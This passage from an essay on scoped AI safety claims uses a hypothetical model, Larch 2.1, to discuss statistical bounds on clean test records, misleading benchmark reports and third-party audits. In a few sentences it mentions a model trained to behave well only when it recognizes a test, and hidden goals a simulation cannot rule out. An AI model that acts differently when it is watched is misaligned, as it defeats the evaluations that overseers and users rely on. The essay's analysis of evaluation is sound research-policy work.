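The table has no column for low overall risk, because nobody tested it. To claim that Larch 2.1 is safe for patients, the company would need to run a trial with human participants, like the one Bean and colleagues ran, and state how much harm is acceptable. It would also have to drop the word "aligned," at least in the strict sense, because a simulation can't rule out hidden goals if the model may have recognized the test.

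An honest headline can be short. The company could write that Larch 2.1 "gave no self-harm methods in 1,000 test requests and got 94% of medicine questions right, but 2 of 50 attackers made it help with fraud". That is less impressive than "safe and aligned", which is probably why companies seldom write such headlines.

### What a clean record can prove

The 0.3% in the first column comes from the 3/*n* rule that also showed how many outputs Pieces would have had to check. To derive it, suppose that every use of a model has the same chance *p* of failure, and that the tests are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

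(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The 0.3% figure is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the tests, not a prediction, since a rate of zero would fit them too. One failure in *n* tests raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

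This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and the tests of Larch 2.1 consisted of single requests. Suppose that 10% of real requests for self-harm methods come late in long conversations, where the model complies 5% of the time, and that it never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million such requests, which exceeds the maximum of 3,000 implied by the bound. Running more tests of the same kind would make the bound less accurate. After 10,000 single requests without a failure, it would fall to 0.03%, while the real rate stayed at 0.5%.

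The tests may also be less independent than they look. If testers write 50 requests and reword each of them 20 times, they have 1,000 prompts but perhaps little more evidence than 50 would give. A run with no failures might then show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6% (3/50). Attackers cause a different problem because they search for a prompt that works and then share it, rather than picking prompts at random. And a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, like the one Santos-Grueiro trained, could pass any number of tests.

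Tests can also be harsher than real use, which makes the failure rate look higher than it is. Hsu and Arnesen found this for all six models they compared. A count of clean tests is therefore of little use unless the developer also explains where the test cases came from.

### Long reports that few people read

The most obvious objection to scoped claims is that hardly anyone will read them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website, turns developers' reports on 28 models into trading cards. Its card for GPT-6 Astra lists "28k words", apparently the length of the original report, which would take about two hours to read. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* points out that a 90-page report may disclose more than a short web page and still be less useful to someone looking for one fact. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers read evaluation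 reports only at a high level and that other evaluators use them more.

Adding words to a label may not change behaviour either, as the warnings about flattering chatbots showed. That is a good reason to keep the full table for Larch 2.1 off a product page, but a weaker reason not to write it, because hospital buyers, journalists, competitors and regulators can read it on other people's behalf. The headline matters more for everyone else, so it should also be a short claim that states its scope. If it is vague, a precise table beneath it would not help most readers.

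### Precise claims that mislead

An exact claim can still give the wrong impression. OpenAI's report on o3 said the model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed and colleagues recount. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not how it might have affected the comparison.

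In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 article on claims about AI's general ability, Lawrence Chan concluded that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about benchmarks are almost always correct. Chan's examples also show that a correct score can still mislead. OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that let the model reason step by step, and compared it with competitors' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the competitors' test conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

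Chan also gives an example about safety. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. It treated the stages as five separate questions, which set a stricter standard for statistical significance at each stage. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that the combined results showed a significant effect for people with some expertise. A report like this can have correct figures and still reach a conclusion that depends on a choice few readers would notice.

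More detail therefore improves a scoped claim only if it is the right detail. STREAM deals with part of the problem by having developers explain any departures from a test's usual method and say whether they decided in advance how to interpret the results. Comparing results from different sources also helps. EvalEval, a project that collects such results, flags pairs of scores that came from different versions of the same benchmark.

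### Legal risk and flattering scopes

Companies may also fear that disclosure will be used against them. A developer that follows STREAM reveals internal disagreements and names the evidence that would prove it wrong, and both could help a plaintiff. Florida has already relied on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily.

A narrow claim is easier to defend than a broad one. The makers of Larch 2.1 would need much less evidence to support "470 of 500 right" than to support every reasonable meaning of "safe". Some of the proposals also limit what becomes public. Under STREAM, a developer can show dangerous details to an outside body, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened audit reports while boards, and in some cases regulators, get the full text. They also recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith,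 provided it leaves no gap in liability. A company would still be at risk if its honest report showed that its advertising was false, and that is probably how it should be.

I find no such easy answer to the objection that companies will choose flattering scopes.

The makers of Larch 2.1 could truthfully publish only the reliability column and leave out the attackers who succeeded. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. The danger is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in stricter rules for auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the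 public.

One partial remedy, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, is to let auditors choose the measures and widen the scope when they find something worrying. Another would be a fixed list of properties for each kind of product, on which any untested property must be marked "not tested". A parent who saw "long conversations with teenagers: not tested" would learn more from that entry than from a high score on something else. Someone would still have to write the list, and developers will lobby over its contents.

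### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Independent checks on AI developers have spread faster than precise wording in claims about AI. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another to register them, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license them. The coalition, a campaign group, advised lawmakers on some of these measures. The Illinois act is mainly about catastrophic risk, so a developer could presumably pass the audit and still sell a chatbot that makes up drug interactions.

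Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed at the federal level to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Desai objects that the underlying accord, signed in September, doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

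Auditors may also struggle to do the work well. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. To keep up, one commercial scheme combines an established audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai calls the scheme promising. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says that AVERI, the organization behind the assurance levels, plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

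Work on the wording of reports is at an earlier stage. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to state a test's purpose, its method and the uses it is meant to inform. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, to suit the rules in California, New York and the European Union. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared collection of about 230,000 test results, which should make discrepancies between sources easier to spot.

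No experiment appears to have tested yet whether people who read a scoped claim draw fewer false conclusions than people who read "safe". Researchers could test this cheaply by showing one group the original announcement for Larch 2.1 and another group the rewritten headline, then asking both whether they would check Larch 2.1's advice about a medicine.
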